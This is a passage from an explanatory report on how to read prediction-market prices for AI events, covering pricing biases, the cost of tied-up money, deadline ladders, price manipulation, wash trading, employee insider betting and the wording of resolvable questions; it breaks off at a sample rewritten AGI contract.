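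Trading costs make the bias worse for some buyers but don't explain it. A one-cent gap between bid and ask is a fifth of the price of a 5-cent contract. Polymarket users who accepted a seller's price for a long shot lost 31% on the average contract, compared with 3.5% for those who posted an offer and waited. But weighted by dollars, the losses were 22% and 18%. Long shots also lost money in contracts with no reported fee. In some events with several candidates, Polymarket reduces the cash that traders need to bet against long shots. If a shortage of cash kept prices too high, losses should be smaller in those events, but they were larger.

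Heavy trading doesn't remove the bias toward overpricing long shots. Long shots on Polymarket lost 29 cents per dollar in the contracts with the most previous trading and 4 cents in those with the least. When Bürgi and colleagues sorted Kalshi contracts into five groups by volume, the bias appeared in all five. This counts against the idea that overpricing fades as more money arrives, at least for the amounts these exchanges have attracted so far.

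Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, examined 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too much on "Yes" in markets that mostly settle "No". Perhaps the same losses arise because people like to bet that something will happen, whatever the price. Both this fondness for "Yes" and favourite-longshot bias imply that a cheap "Yes" contract is overpriced. At 70 cents, however, favourite-longshot bias makes a "Yes" contract too cheap, while a general fondness for "Yes" makes it too expensive.

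### Differences by subject and time to resolution

Lionel Page and Robert Clemen reported in 2013 that the bias on the Intrade exchange depended on how long a contract had left to run. According to Bürgi and colleagues' summary, long shots were overpriced in contracts well over ten days from closing, but prices close to the end showed no significant error. Page and Clemen attributed this to traders discounting a payout they have to wait for. That can't explain the losses on Kalshi, which occurred within ten days of closing, including on the last day.

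Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured how the error varies with subject and time, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le summarises each group of trades with a slope b. If "Yes" contracts have no general tendency to be too dear or too cheap, a price p corresponds to a chance of

pᵇ / (pᵇ + (1 − p)ᵇ).

When the slope b is 1, prices need no correction. When b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so events priced below 50% are less likely than their prices imply, and those priced above 50% are more likely. Political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a week from closing had a slope of 1.83, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a chance of about 83%.

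The average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month before closing, so prices far from closing were generally too close to 50%. More than a month ahead, the slope was 1.74 for sports, 1.73 for politics, 1.37 for weather, 1.36 for cryptocurrency, 1.20 for finance and 0.96 for entertainment. Le estimates that about half of the variation in slopes across groups of trades is noise.

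The two Kalshi studies differ on politics, which has by far the largest errors of any subject in Le's results but one of the weakest biases in those of Bürgi and colleagues. Le counts trades, covers all of 2025 and leaves out prices below 5 cents and above 95. Bürgi and colleagues take one price a day from each contract, and two-thirds of their prices are at most 10 cents or at least 90. A correction based on either study therefore reflects its sampling method as well as traders' errors.

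Favourite-longshot bias can even reverse, as it did in some weather markets. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied bets on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. Two days before the temperature peaked, contracts below 10 cents were overpriced by about 0.9 points. Six hours before the peak, contracts between 75 and 95 cents were overpriced by about 10 points, whereas favourite-longshot bias would make them underpriced. Qiu and Qiu also simulated 11,924 purchases of "No" against the long shots. These bets won 97.8% of the time but lost 0.2% overall after fees.

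The prices can still be useful despite these problems. Felix Reichenbach, who studied Polymarket with Martin Walther, told Investment Officer that prediction markets could have "practical value for investors". Le describes their work and the Kalshi research as showing that prices are informative but have biases large enough to matter to traders. Le's analysis has no technology category, and when Le left one subject out and tried to predict its slopes from the others, the predictions were poor. An average over politics, sport and weather is therefore a weak guide to AI.

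### The cost of locked-up money

Page and Clemen's point about waiting matters more for AI than for most subjects because many AI contracts have deadlines years away. Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening within a year, and a trader can earn 4% on cash elsewhere. A "No" contract pays 97 cents on average a year from now, so the trader should pay no more than 0.97/1.04, or 93.3 cents, which would grow to 97 cents in a savings account. "Yes" can therefore trade at 6.7 cents, more than twice the true chance, and traders can't beat the return on cash by correcting it.

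The general rule also has a lower limit. If the true chance is q, the yearly interest rate is r and the deadline is T years away, no trade against a price P beats the savings account as long as

q / (1 + r)ᵀ ≤ P ≤ 1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)ᵀ.

Below the lower limit it pays to buy "Yes", and above the upper limit it pays to buy "No". Between the two, both sides do better with their money in the bank. The range widens quickly with time. At 4% interest it looks like this:

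| True chance | "Yes" price with one year to run | "Yes" price with five years to run |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9 to 6.7 cents | 2.5 to 20.3 cents |
| 10% | 9.6 to 13.5 cents | 8.2 to 26.0 cents |
| 50% | 48.1 to 51.9 cents | 41.1 to 58.9 cents |

A five-year contract on an AGI announcement could trade at 20 cents when the true chance is 3%, and a well-informed trader with plenty of money would still not bet against it. If the trader expects 10% a year from other investments, as someone bullish on AI shares might, the price could rise to about 40 cents before betting against it became worthwhile.

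Locking up money until a contract resolves helps a mispricing persist but doesn't cause it. Someone still has to want "Yes" at 20 cents, whether from optimism, a taste for long odds or a wish for insurance. The person betting against an unlikely event puts up most of the dollar and so bears most of the cost of waiting, as does the "Yes" buyer when the event is likely. Waiting therefore lets cheap contracts stay overpriced and expensive ones underpriced, which is the pattern Page and Clemen found.

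Forgone interest also affects who trades at all. Suppose a "Yes" buyer and a "No" buyer together put up the $1 a contract pays, plan to hold to the end, and could both earn 4% a year elsewhere. Their probability estimates have to differ by at least 4 percentage points for a one-year contract and 22 points for a five-year one. Two such people who put the chance of an AGI announcement at 30% and 45% would have no reason to bet against each other over five years. People who disagree more strongly would set the price. Traders who expect to sell early need less disagreement to trade.

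Interest on open positions would remove most of this distortion. If an exchange paid 3% a year on the money in a contract, a trader who could earn 4% elsewhere would give up only about 1% a year, and the upper limit for the five-year contract on a 3% event would fall from 20 cents to about 8. Anyone quoting a price for a distant deadline should check what interest, if any, the exchange pays on that contract. Interest hardly matters for a contract with ten days left, because 4% a year comes to about a tenth of a per cent over that time.

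### What a deadline ladder reveals about timing

Each price on a deadline ladder combines the chance that the event happens with the chance that it happens in time. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, separated the two using Polymarket's ladders on wars and diplomacy. One ladder was on when the United States would strike Iran. On 21 February 2026, "Yes" cost 20 cents for a deadline of 28 February, 63 cents for 31 March and 75 cents for 31 December. The strike came on 28 February.

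The 20-cent price did not mean that traders thought a strike unlikely. Fan and colleagues write the price for a deadline d as

F(d) = π × G(d),

where π is the chance that the event happens by the last deadline on the ladder, and G(d) is the chance that it happens by d if it happens at all. Here π was 0.75 and G was 0.20/0.75, or about 0.27. Traders thought a strike would probably come, but not that week.

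Across 282 ladders, prices contained much more information about whether events would happen than about when. Fan and colleagues compared the prices with simple forecasts, such as one that spreads the same total chance evenly over the remaining days. Only about an eighth of the information that prices added concerned timing, and there is only weak evidence that they beat the even spread at all. When prices implied less than a 20% chance of an event, their timing was less accurate than the even spread's. One day before an event became public, the date implied by prices was typically 18 days too late.

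The same split works for AI. Kalshi's April 2026 ladder priced an AGI announcement by OpenAI at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030, so π is 0.44. If the announcement comes before 2030, there is a 34% chance that it comes before 2027 and a 59% chance that it comes before 2028. Spreading the 44% evenly would have produced prices of about 11% and 24% for the two earlier deadlines. The actual prices were a few points higher, so traders expected an announcement slightly sooner than an even spread would imply.

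A reader can also use the ladder to see how near an event seems. Assuming the probability was spread evenly up to the first deadline, a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027 meant about a 5% chance in the following 90 days. Fan and colleagues tested this kind of reading as a seven-day warning, counting any figure of at least 50% as a warning. Warnings from the whole ladder were right 45% of the time, compared with 24% for those from a single contract. But the ladder gave fewer warnings and caught only 19% of the events, while the single contract caught 44%.

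Waiting costs distort the prices for later deadlines most. In June 2026, Kalshi's ladder on any company announcing AGI stood at 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. Taken literally, these prices imply a chance of about 33% a year until the end of 2028, 19% in 2029 if nobody had announced by then, and only 7% in 2030 on the same basis. The simpler explanation for the low 2030 figure is that few people want to pay 73 cents and wait four and a half years for a dollar, though traders may also have thought that companies would have stopped using the term by then. At 4% interest, a price of 73 cents is consistent with any chance from 68% to 87%. People often subtract one price on a ladder from the next to find the chance for a single year, and the answer can therefore be badly wrong.

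Geopolitical events are an imperfect guide to AI. A surprise announcement by OpenAI might resemble a military strike, since a few people decide both in private. A scheduled model release may be closer to the 51 central-bank decisions that Fan and colleagues used for comparison. Prices favoured the right outcome a day ahead in all of the central-bank decisions, but in only 56% of the geopolitical events.

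### Adjusting a price of 5% or 70%

The evidence suggests several corrections, whose results are much closer together at a price of 5 cents than at 70. The rows for contracts more than a month from resolution are based on Le's slopes and the assumption of no general lean towards "Yes" or "No".

| Basis for the correction | Chance implied by 5 cents | Chance implied by 70 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, "Yes" contracts in their last ten days | 3.4% | 70.6% |
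| Polymarket, technology contracts below 10 cents | about 4% | no estimate |
| Kalshi average, more than a month ahead | 2.0% | 75% |
| Kalshi politics, more than a month ahead | 0.6% | 81% |
| Kalshi entertainment, more than a month ahead | 5.6% | 69% |
| Five years to run, 4% interest forgone | 0% to 6.1% | 63% to 85% |

If an AI contract trades at 5 cents and closes within a few months, a reader can reasonably put the chance of the event at 3% or 4%. Nearly all the evidence suggests that the price is too high, and a preference for "Yes" would raise it, as would a preference for long shots. The adjustment is only one or two percentage points, but it matters to anyone who multiplies the probability by a large loss or compares it with another small risk.

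A price of 70 cents is better left uncorrected. The average slope would raise it to 75%, but that slope comes from markets on other subjects, and a mild tendency to overpay for "Yes" would cancel the increase. Correcting it to 81% or 83% would assume that AI markets behave like political ones. On an AGI contract, uncertainty about how the exchange would rule on a vague announcement can also easily exceed the five-point correction.

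The loss on cheap contracts, the slope for distant ones and the cost of waiting partly measure the same error, so adding these corrections together would count it several times. They are also averages over thousands of contracts, so a particular 5-cent contract may be priced correctly or even too low.

There is no track record for adjusting prices on contracts with deadlines several years away. The Polymarket data used by Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe cover less than three and a half years, so they can't include a contract that ran for five. Le's longest category covers everything over a month. Interest rates can be used to calculate how far off a distant price could be before traders had a reason to correct it, but not how far off it actually is. A price of 5 cents on AGI within five years is consistent with any chance up to about 6%, and a price of 70 cents with anything from 63% to 85%.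 A newspaper can't narrow either range from the price alone.

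## Manipulation and inside information in thin markets

The price of an AGI contract can also be wrong because one person pushed it, and on some contracts a few hundred dollars might be enough to do that. By late May 2026, Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI had drawn about $77,000 in total trading, but only $8 of that came in the latest day. In April, Kalshi's contracts on any company announcing AGI had open interest (the value of outstanding contracts) of $1,000 to $4,000.

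Model releases attract far more money. The Information reported in late 2025 that bets on OpenAI's latest model totaled nearly $10 million, about 130 times the AGI contract's total. Pushing the price in a market of that size is much harder, but an OpenAI employee who knows the release date can win much more there.

### What it costs to move a price

How easily a price moves depends on the amount offered for purchase or sale near the current price, which neither trading volume nor open interest measures. The simplest case is a market where a formula sets all the offers.

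Robin Hanson devised such a formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule. An automated trader stands ready to sell "Yes" or "No" to anyone and raises the price of whichever side people buy. If it has sold Y "Yes" contracts and N "No" contracts, its price for "Yes" is

p = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)),

where b is a number that the market's sponsor chooses. A larger b means that each purchase moves the price less. Buying enough "Yes" to raise the price from p₀ to p₁ costs

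b × ln((1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)).

With b = 1,000, doubling the price from 14% to 28% costs 1,000 × ln(0.86/0.72), or about $178, and the buyer gets 871 contracts. If the true chance is 14%, those contracts are worth $122 on average, so the buyer's expected loss is about $56. The sponsor also risks money, because the automated trader can lose up to b × ln 2, or $693, in a market that opens at 50%. Making the price ten times harder to move would mean risking ten times as much.

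Undoing the push takes more money than making it. A trader who wants to bring the price back to 14% by buying "No" has to spend $693 on 871 contracts. These are worth $749 on average, so the trader expects to gain the $56 that the manipulator lost, a return of 8%. On a contract that runs for several years, a savings account would pay more. (Someone who already holds "Yes" contracts can push the price down by selling them, which requires no new money.)

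Kalshi and Polymarket use order books instead, so the cost depends on which offers happen to be open. Suppose the best bid for "Yes" is 13 cents and these are the cheapest offers to sell:

| Contracts on offer | Price | Cost of buying them all |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15 cents | $30 |
| 300 | 18 cents | $54 |
| 400 | 22 cents | $88 |
| 300 | 26 cents | $78 |

A buyer who takes all 1,200 contracts spends $250. If the next offer is at 29 cents and the buyer posts a bid at 27, the midpoint is 28 cents, and Polymarket displays 28%. If the true probability is 14%, the contracts are worth $168 on average, so the buyer's expected loss is $82 before fees. The higher price may not last, because other traders can post offers at 15 cents or sell to the 27-cent bid at any time.

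In a very thin order book, a trader can move the displayed probability with almost no money. If the best bid is 10 cents and the best offer is 20, Polymarket displays the midpoint, 15%. A trader who bids 18 cents raises the display to 19% without buying anything, and risks only that someone will accept the bid. When the gap is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the last traded price instead. If the best bid is 8 cents and the best offer is 28, buying five contracts for $1.40 makes the site display 28%.

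### How long a push lasts

Whether these pushes matter depends on how quickly other traders reverse them. In 2004, an investor attacked a much busier market, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election that drew more than $15 million in trading on the Dublin exchange TradeSports. TradeSports confirmed that this investor's trades drove the price from 54 to 10 in about three minutes on the afternoon of 15 October.

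Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, examined the exchange's record of every trade. They could no longer detect a significant effect on the price three minutes after the selling stopped. An earlier attack, on 13 September, had lowered the price by 13 points over 14 minutes, and its effect lasted about 45 minutes longer. They estimated that the October attacker would have lost more than a tenth of the money by buying the contracts back immediately.

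Even so, Rhode and Strumpf think the October attack could count as a success. It took an investment of about $20,000 and got into The Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. An AI company or an enthusiast who wants a headline about rising odds of AGI likewise needs the price to hold only until a journalist sees it.

Rhode and Strumpf found a similar pattern in New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944, when party operatives bet openly and accused each other of distorting the odds. In 1916, Democrats complained that money was going to Wall Street to lengthen Woodrow Wilson's odds and discourage upstate farmers from voting for him. After suspected attacks like this, prices returned to near their earlier level within days. Rhode and Strumpf also made random investments in the Iowa market on the 2000 presidential election, totaling about 2% of its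 trading. Prices typically recovered within a few hours.

Laboratory evidence is also fairly reassuring. In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Hanson, Oprea and Porter gave some traders an extra incentive to manipulate the price. Those traders made biased offers, but the others changed the prices at which they would trade, and the market was no less accurate. One reason, according to Hanson and Oprea's later model, is that traders who know which way a manipulator is likely to push allow for it, so the average push has no effect on the price. Traders in AGI contracts could similarly discount a rise that looks like hype, if enough of them are paying attention.

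A much larger experiment had a less reassuring result. For *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) traded in 817 markets on Manifold, many of them about AI, between December 2023 and April 2024. They chose at random whether to raise each market's price by five percentage points, lower it by five, or leave it alone. They spent at most 200 mana per market, then worth $2 as a charitable donation.

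The pushes initially put the first two groups about 10 points apart. If other traders had fully corrected the prices, the gap would have closed, but it was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Among markets that had not yet resolved, the gap after 60 days was 5.9 points, so about three points of a typical five-point push remained.

Recovery was faster in busier markets and in those where traders could check the price against another forecast:

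| Characteristic | Share of the push reversed after a week | Share reversed in other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| More traders than the median | 33% | 17% |
| More comments | 31% | 16% |
| Higher total trading volume | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these characteristics at random, so a busy market may recover faster for some other reason, such as a better-known subject. But the pattern matches their model, in which a push can last for two reasons. Traders dislike risk and have limited money, so they stop before they have fully corrected the price. They may also take the new price as a sign that somebody knows something and change their own estimates. In a simulated market of 11 traders with widely spread opinions,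 trading reversed only about 40% of a push from 50% to 55%, and it reversed none of the push when every trader adopted the market price as their own belief.

The election markets recovered faster than most of these markets partly because they had more money and because voters could compare the odds with polls or, before polling existed, with extensive campaign news. The October attack was also so large that it was hard to mistake for a reaction to news. A rise from 14% to 19% in the odds of an AGI announcement gives traders little reason for suspicion, and they disagree too much about AGI to have a shared idea of the right price. Metaculus forecasts are only a rough check because their questions define AGI by tests instead of a company's statement.

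Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets that would resolve after 2025 because, they said, very long-running markets are less typical of other platforms, but they acknowledged that such markets may be relatively easy to manipulate. The effect of manipulating the price of a long-dated AGI contract could therefore last even longer than in their experiment. On the other hand, trading in the average market in their experiment had totaled about 1,900 mana, or $19, compared with $77,000 for Polymarket's AGI contract.

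A follow-up used 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi moved each price up or down by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. Six days later, the prices they had raised were still higher on average than those they had lowered. In markets with recent trading, traders reversed 43% of the change, compared with 51% in similar mana markets, so real money made no obvious difference. These markets were also small, averaging $176 in trading. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a change of the same size could last longer in a very large market because it would cost more to reverse, but nobody has tested this.

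Manipulation can also do harm without changing the price. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, report a laboratory experiment in which people had to make decisions using market prices. When the market contained manipulators, the decision-makers made too little use of the information in the prices. Suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when no one was manipulating the market.

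### Fake volume

Traders can fake high trading volume, which readers often take as a sign that a price is hard to move. In wash trading, which US law prohibits, people buy and sell among accounts they control, or with partners, so that volume rises while nobody's overall position changes.

Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, estimated how common wash trading was on Polymarket from November 2022 to October 2025. They scored each account on how consistently it closed its positions, then repeatedly adjusted the score towards those of its trading partners. Ordinary market makers also close positions quickly, but they trade with all kinds of people. Accounts that kept high scores traded mostly with others like themselves, and the researchers classified trades between such accounts as likely wash trades.

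By this method, nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume was probably wash trading. The share peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% in early October. It ranged from 3% in cryptocurrency markets to 45% in sports markets. These figures are estimates because nobody has a confirmed list of wash trades to check them against.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used a simpler filter that removed much less, only 3.9% of the money. It excluded purchases by accounts that did most of their trading with very few partners. An account that splits its trades equally between two partners just meets the threshold for exclusion, but one that spreads its trades evenly within a ring of 20 accounts falls far below it. The difference in filters probably explains part of the gap between the studies' results, although the studies also cover different periods.

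Neither study gives a figure for AI contracts. If a quarter of the trading in the AGI contract was fake, about $58,000 of the $77,000 total was real, but the fake share could be from almost none to well above a quarter. By default, Polymarket's home page ranks markets by their volume over the past day, so fake trades can also attract attention to a contract. Yash Kanoria, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading "doesn't add liquidity or information to the market".

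Sirolly and colleagues suggest that many wash traders hoped to receive free tokens, since cryptocurrency companies often reward active users when they launch a new token. Polymarket confirmed in October 2025 that it planned to give out tokens this way. At the time, trading was free and users did not have to prove who they were. Under the fees that Polymarket published in late 2026, $10,000 of fake trades at 14 cents would cost about $430, so wash trading should be less common unless people expect the tokens to be worth more than that.

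### Moving the event instead of the price

Moving a market's price changes what newspapers report but not what the contract pays, which depends on the event. A company that controls the event can therefore decide the payout. It can announce AGI on 31 December or 1 January, release a model a day before or after a deadline, or keep its best model off a leaderboard until after the monthly check. Companies choose such dates for ordinary commercial reasons, and no AI company is known to have changed one to win a bet.

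A large AI company has little to gain from manipulating a prediction market, because even a market with $10 million in trading is small compared with the value of a good product launch. An employee could be more tempted. Suppose a contract pays $1 on "Yes" if a model comes out by 30 June, "Yes" costs 80 cents, and an engineer could delay the launch by a day. If enough "No" contracts are on offer at 20 cents, $5,000 buys 25,000 of them, which pay $25,000 if the launch slips past the deadline. The more certain other traders are that the model will come out on time, the cheaper "No" is and the more the engineer gains by delaying the launch.

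Thin trading reduces this temptation on AGI contracts. In a market that uses Hanson's formula with b = 1,000, an executive who secretly plans to announce AGI could spend $1,000 on "Yes" when the price is 14 cents. The purchase would push the price to 68 cents and yield only 2,586 contracts, for a profit of $1,586. That is little reward for risking the job, and the jump in price would alert everyone else. Price manipulation is therefore the greater danger on AGI contracts, while release and leaderboard contracts offer more to people who know or control the outcome.

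### Employees who bet on their own companies

In early 2026, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff that the company had fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired's report, adds that OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. OpenAI's policies prohibit employees from using confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets.

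The financial data firm Unusual Whales searched Polymarket's public records for other cases and flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected inside trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, including the releases of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In November 2023, two days after Altman lost his job as chief executive, a new account bet that he would return. It made more than $16,000 and never traded again. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, about four times the AGI contract's total trading volume as of late May 2026.

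The browser bets are hard to dismiss as luck, but they don't prove that 13 employees cheated. One person may have controlled several of the accounts, and outsiders may have heard a rumour. Unusual Whales chose suspects partly by how new their accounts were and how much they staked, and some people who fit that description will win by chance. A count of new accounts that made similar bets and lost would help show how unusual these winners were.

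The largest case involving an AI company's employee concerned search rankings, not AI milestones. On 27 May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Spagnuolo risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket in seven weeks of late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. Fortune (2026) reports that, as alleged in the complaint, he first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar to top the year's search trends, then placed new bets after Google's internal data showed the singer D4vd in the lead. Spagnuolo's lawyer declined to comment, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026).

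A contract on an AI release creates the same opportunity. The company has the answer in internal systems that many employees may be able to see, and the public finds out later. The Information reported in late 2025 that companies were scrambling to stop such bets. Employers were still working on their policies the following September, when Parisi's *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* relayed experts' advice to add rules and training. Rules like OpenAI's, which cover the use of confidential information, can be hard to apply. An employee who has heard of no plan to announce AGI might buy "No" at 86 cents, and it would be hard to show whether that bet relied on confidential knowledge or on an opinion that many outsiders share.

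### What exchanges and prosecutors have done

US authorities became more accommodating to Polymarket in 2025. Sirolly and colleagues note that by July the Justice Department and the CFTC had closed their investigations of the company. Polymarket had also bought QCX, a US derivatives exchange, as it prepared to return to the American market. Its main site then formally excluded US residents, though they could get around the restriction by disguising their location.

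The following year brought more enforcement against individual traders. Prosecutors charged Spagnuolo about a month after charging a US Army Special Forces sergeant with using classified information about a military operation. Announcing the Google case, US Attorney Jay Clayton said the charges reinforced a decades-old message about corporate insiders. Prosecutors evidently think existing law covers prediction markets, since one of the charges against Spagnuolo is under the Commodity Exchange Act and carries up to 10 years in prison.

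Kalshi has also punished a trader itself, fining an editor for the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 and suspending him for two years. It announced in February 2026 that he had traded about $4,000 on markets related to MrBeast's videos with "near-perfect" success. His employer fired him the following month, Fortune (2026) reported. In October, Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets on the appointment of Katie Zacharia, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026).

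Tarek Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, argues that transparent trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). Polymarket's public trading records give his argument some support, since Unusual Whales used them to find the browser bets. But the records don't reveal who owns each account, and the people who get caught may be the careless ones. The MrBeast editor kept winning on one narrow subject, whereas an engineer who placed a single $500 bet on a release date would look much like any other trader who guessed right.

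### Whether inside trading improves the price

The case for allowing inside trading is that it puts true information into the price. In Kyle's model, an insider's orders move the price towards the truth. The suspicious bets on OpenAI launching a browser presumably left people who wanted to know about the launch better informed, whoever placed them. Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information and called their bets a "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

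How much readers gain from insider trades depends on when insiders trade. The browser bets came within 40 hours of the launch, so the public learned about it at most a day or two early. That could matter to a competitor or an investor, but it does little for someone planning for AI over the next five years. Insiders who bet months ahead would provide more useful information, but they would have to tie up their money for longer, and the company might change its plans in the meantime.

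The other objection is that insiders take money from everyone else, who may stop trading. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed in 1985 how this affects a market maker who can't tell which traders are insiders. Let p be the chance of the event as the market maker sees it, and μ the share of traders who know the outcome. The rest buy or sell at random. To break even, the market maker has to set

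ask = p(μ + (1 − μ)/2) / (pμ + (1 − μ)/2)

bid = p(1 − μ)/2 / ((1 − p)μ + (1 − μ)/2).

If the probability p is 14% and a tenth of traders are insiders, the market maker buys at about 12 cents and sells at 17. If half are insiders, the market maker buys at 5 cents and sells at 33. Someone who puts the chance at 20% would buy at 17 cents but not at 33. With a 28-cent gap between the two prices, the probability shown on Polymarket's site could also be out of date.

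Insiders help most when they are a small minority among many traders. This is plausible for a popular contract on a model release. On an AGI contract with $8 of trading in a day, an insider would find almost nobody to bet against, and the few people who post offers would have good reason to withdraw them if they suspected OpenAI staff were trading.

Allowing insider trading could also make prices easier to manipulate. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, the effect of a manipulative trade lasts longer when traders treat price changes as information, which they have more reason to do if they think insiders are active. Suppose somebody spends $178 to raise the price of an AGI contract that uses Hanson's formula from 14% to 28%. Traders who believe that employees never bet would see an opportunity to buy "No", but those who believe that employees often bet might leave the price at 28% or even buy "Yes".

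## How to write an AI question that can be resolved

An exchange has little control over who trades an AGI contract or what they know, but it controls the wording. A common way to check a draft question is the clairvoyance test, which the question passes if someone who knew every future fact could answer it without asking what it means.

### The clairvoyance test

The test comes from decision analysis, the study of how to make choices under uncertainty. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) told interviewers to apply it before asking an expert for a probability. Its example of a bad question was the price of wheat in 1980. A clairvoyant would have to ask how much wheat, what kind, on what date, at which exchange, and whether to give the buying or the selling price. The manual preferred the closing price of 10,000 bushels at the Chicago Commodity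 Exchange on 30 June 1980. Even that version doesn't specify the kind of wheat, which was one of the details the manual had listed as missing.

Ronald Howard's 1988 paper *Decision Analysis* calls this the clarity test and says it "makes sure we know what we are talking about". Howard later specified that the clairvoyant has perfect knowledge but no judgement. Most questions about AGI fail this test because someone could know every answer a model will ever give and still have to decide whether to call it AGI.

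The psychologist Philip Tetlock brought the test into forecasting tournaments. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, used it to define a rigorous question as one that leaves little room for debate afterwards about who was right. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* name the test after Tetlock and give an example that does not clearly pass: whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. The question doesn't explain how to tell such a goal from one they did supply.

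Everyday words can also make a question ambiguous. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. The bet specified a date, a price and a product, but near the deadline it was still unclear what counted as "regularly", "sells" or "a restaurant", and an arbiter had to settle it.

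A question can pass the clairvoyant test and still be impossible to resolve, because a clairvoyant knows what is on a company's private servers and an exchange does not. A question therefore also needs an answer that a stranger with a web browser could find soon after the deadline. Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. That limit is realistic for well-made questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions. An expert with AI assistance resolved 100 of them by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average.

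### Drafting the rules

The question writer first has to decide whether the question is about what a system can do or what a company says. If the rules don't separate the two, nobody can tell which one the price measures. Metaculus's checklist for approving questions advises against questions that depend on someone saying particular words, unless the words are formal or well defined. It gives the example of asking when a losing presidential candidate will concede. People under pressure to make a statement tend to soften it, and forecasters then argue about whether it counts. That standard would rule out a contract on OpenAI announcing AGI. This seems too strict, since people may reasonably want to know what OpenAI will say, but the title should make clear that the contract is about a statement.

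A capability question should specify the system, the conditions and the version of the test. The rules should state how many attempts the system gets, what tools it can use, how long it has and how much human help is allowed. Manifold's olympiad market on public models lacked such rules, so its creator had to decide after the contest whether hints counted. The threshold "at least 85% on ARC-AGI-3" should also include "on the standard setup", because GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 85% on the standard setup but reached it on another.

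The question also needs a source that will still exist at the deadline and that could report a "Yes". The Loebner Prize failed the first condition, and the olympiad prizes failed the second because a private model could not win them. Of the 100 questions that the expert resolved for Bosse and colleagues, three had to be annulled because data were missing. Two relied on sources that did not publish the required figure, and a US government shutdown stopped data collection for the third. A writer can avoid some of these failures by checking that the source has reported the same kind of result before.

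The source should also be able to establish a "No". If nobody reports that OpenAI has released a new model, it almost certainly hasn't. But a laboratory may delay a model over safety concerns and keep quiet about it.

The question should then name a fallback source and state that it applies only when the main source is unavailable. Polymarket's AGI contract names two kinds of evidence but doesn't rank them. The rules should also leave the decision to someone with no money at stake. Polymarket leaves it to token holders, who often have money at stake. Metaculus doesn't let authors resolve their own questions.

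A deadline needs a time zone. If OpenAI publishes a statement at 5 p.m. on 31 December in San Francisco, it is already 1 January in UTC. A deadline usually also needs a later cutoff for evidence. For example, a contract can require the event by 31 December and accept proof until 31 January, which could prevent disputes like the one over Strategy's bitcoin sale. Questions about rankings also need a rule for ties.

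The rules should also cover events that make the question meaningless, such as a merger or a cancelled contest. The payout in that case affects the price from the first day. Let w be the chance that the question becomes meaningless, and q the chance of "Yes" if it doesn't. If the exchange would pay each side 50 cents, a "Yes" contract is worth

0.5w + (1 − w)q.

If both are 10%, the contract is worth 5 + 9 = 14 cents, even though the event has only a 10% chance. "Yes" holders would also have a reason to argue that the question had become meaningless. If the exchange instead cancels the trades and refunds the money, the contract is worth q.

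Finally, question writers should clarify the rules before a disputed case arises. Metaculus strongly discourages changes once forecasting has opened, and typically records any that it makes. An exchange could post its draft rules for a week, invite traders to send in awkward cases, and open trading only after answering them. If it has to clarify later, it is fairest to do so while nobody knows which side will benefit. For example, it is easier to decide whether podcasts count before Altman appears on one.

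### The AGI announcement, rewritten

A contract on OpenAI for 2027 that follows these steps might read as follows.

*Will OpenAI publish a claim to have built AGI in 2027?*

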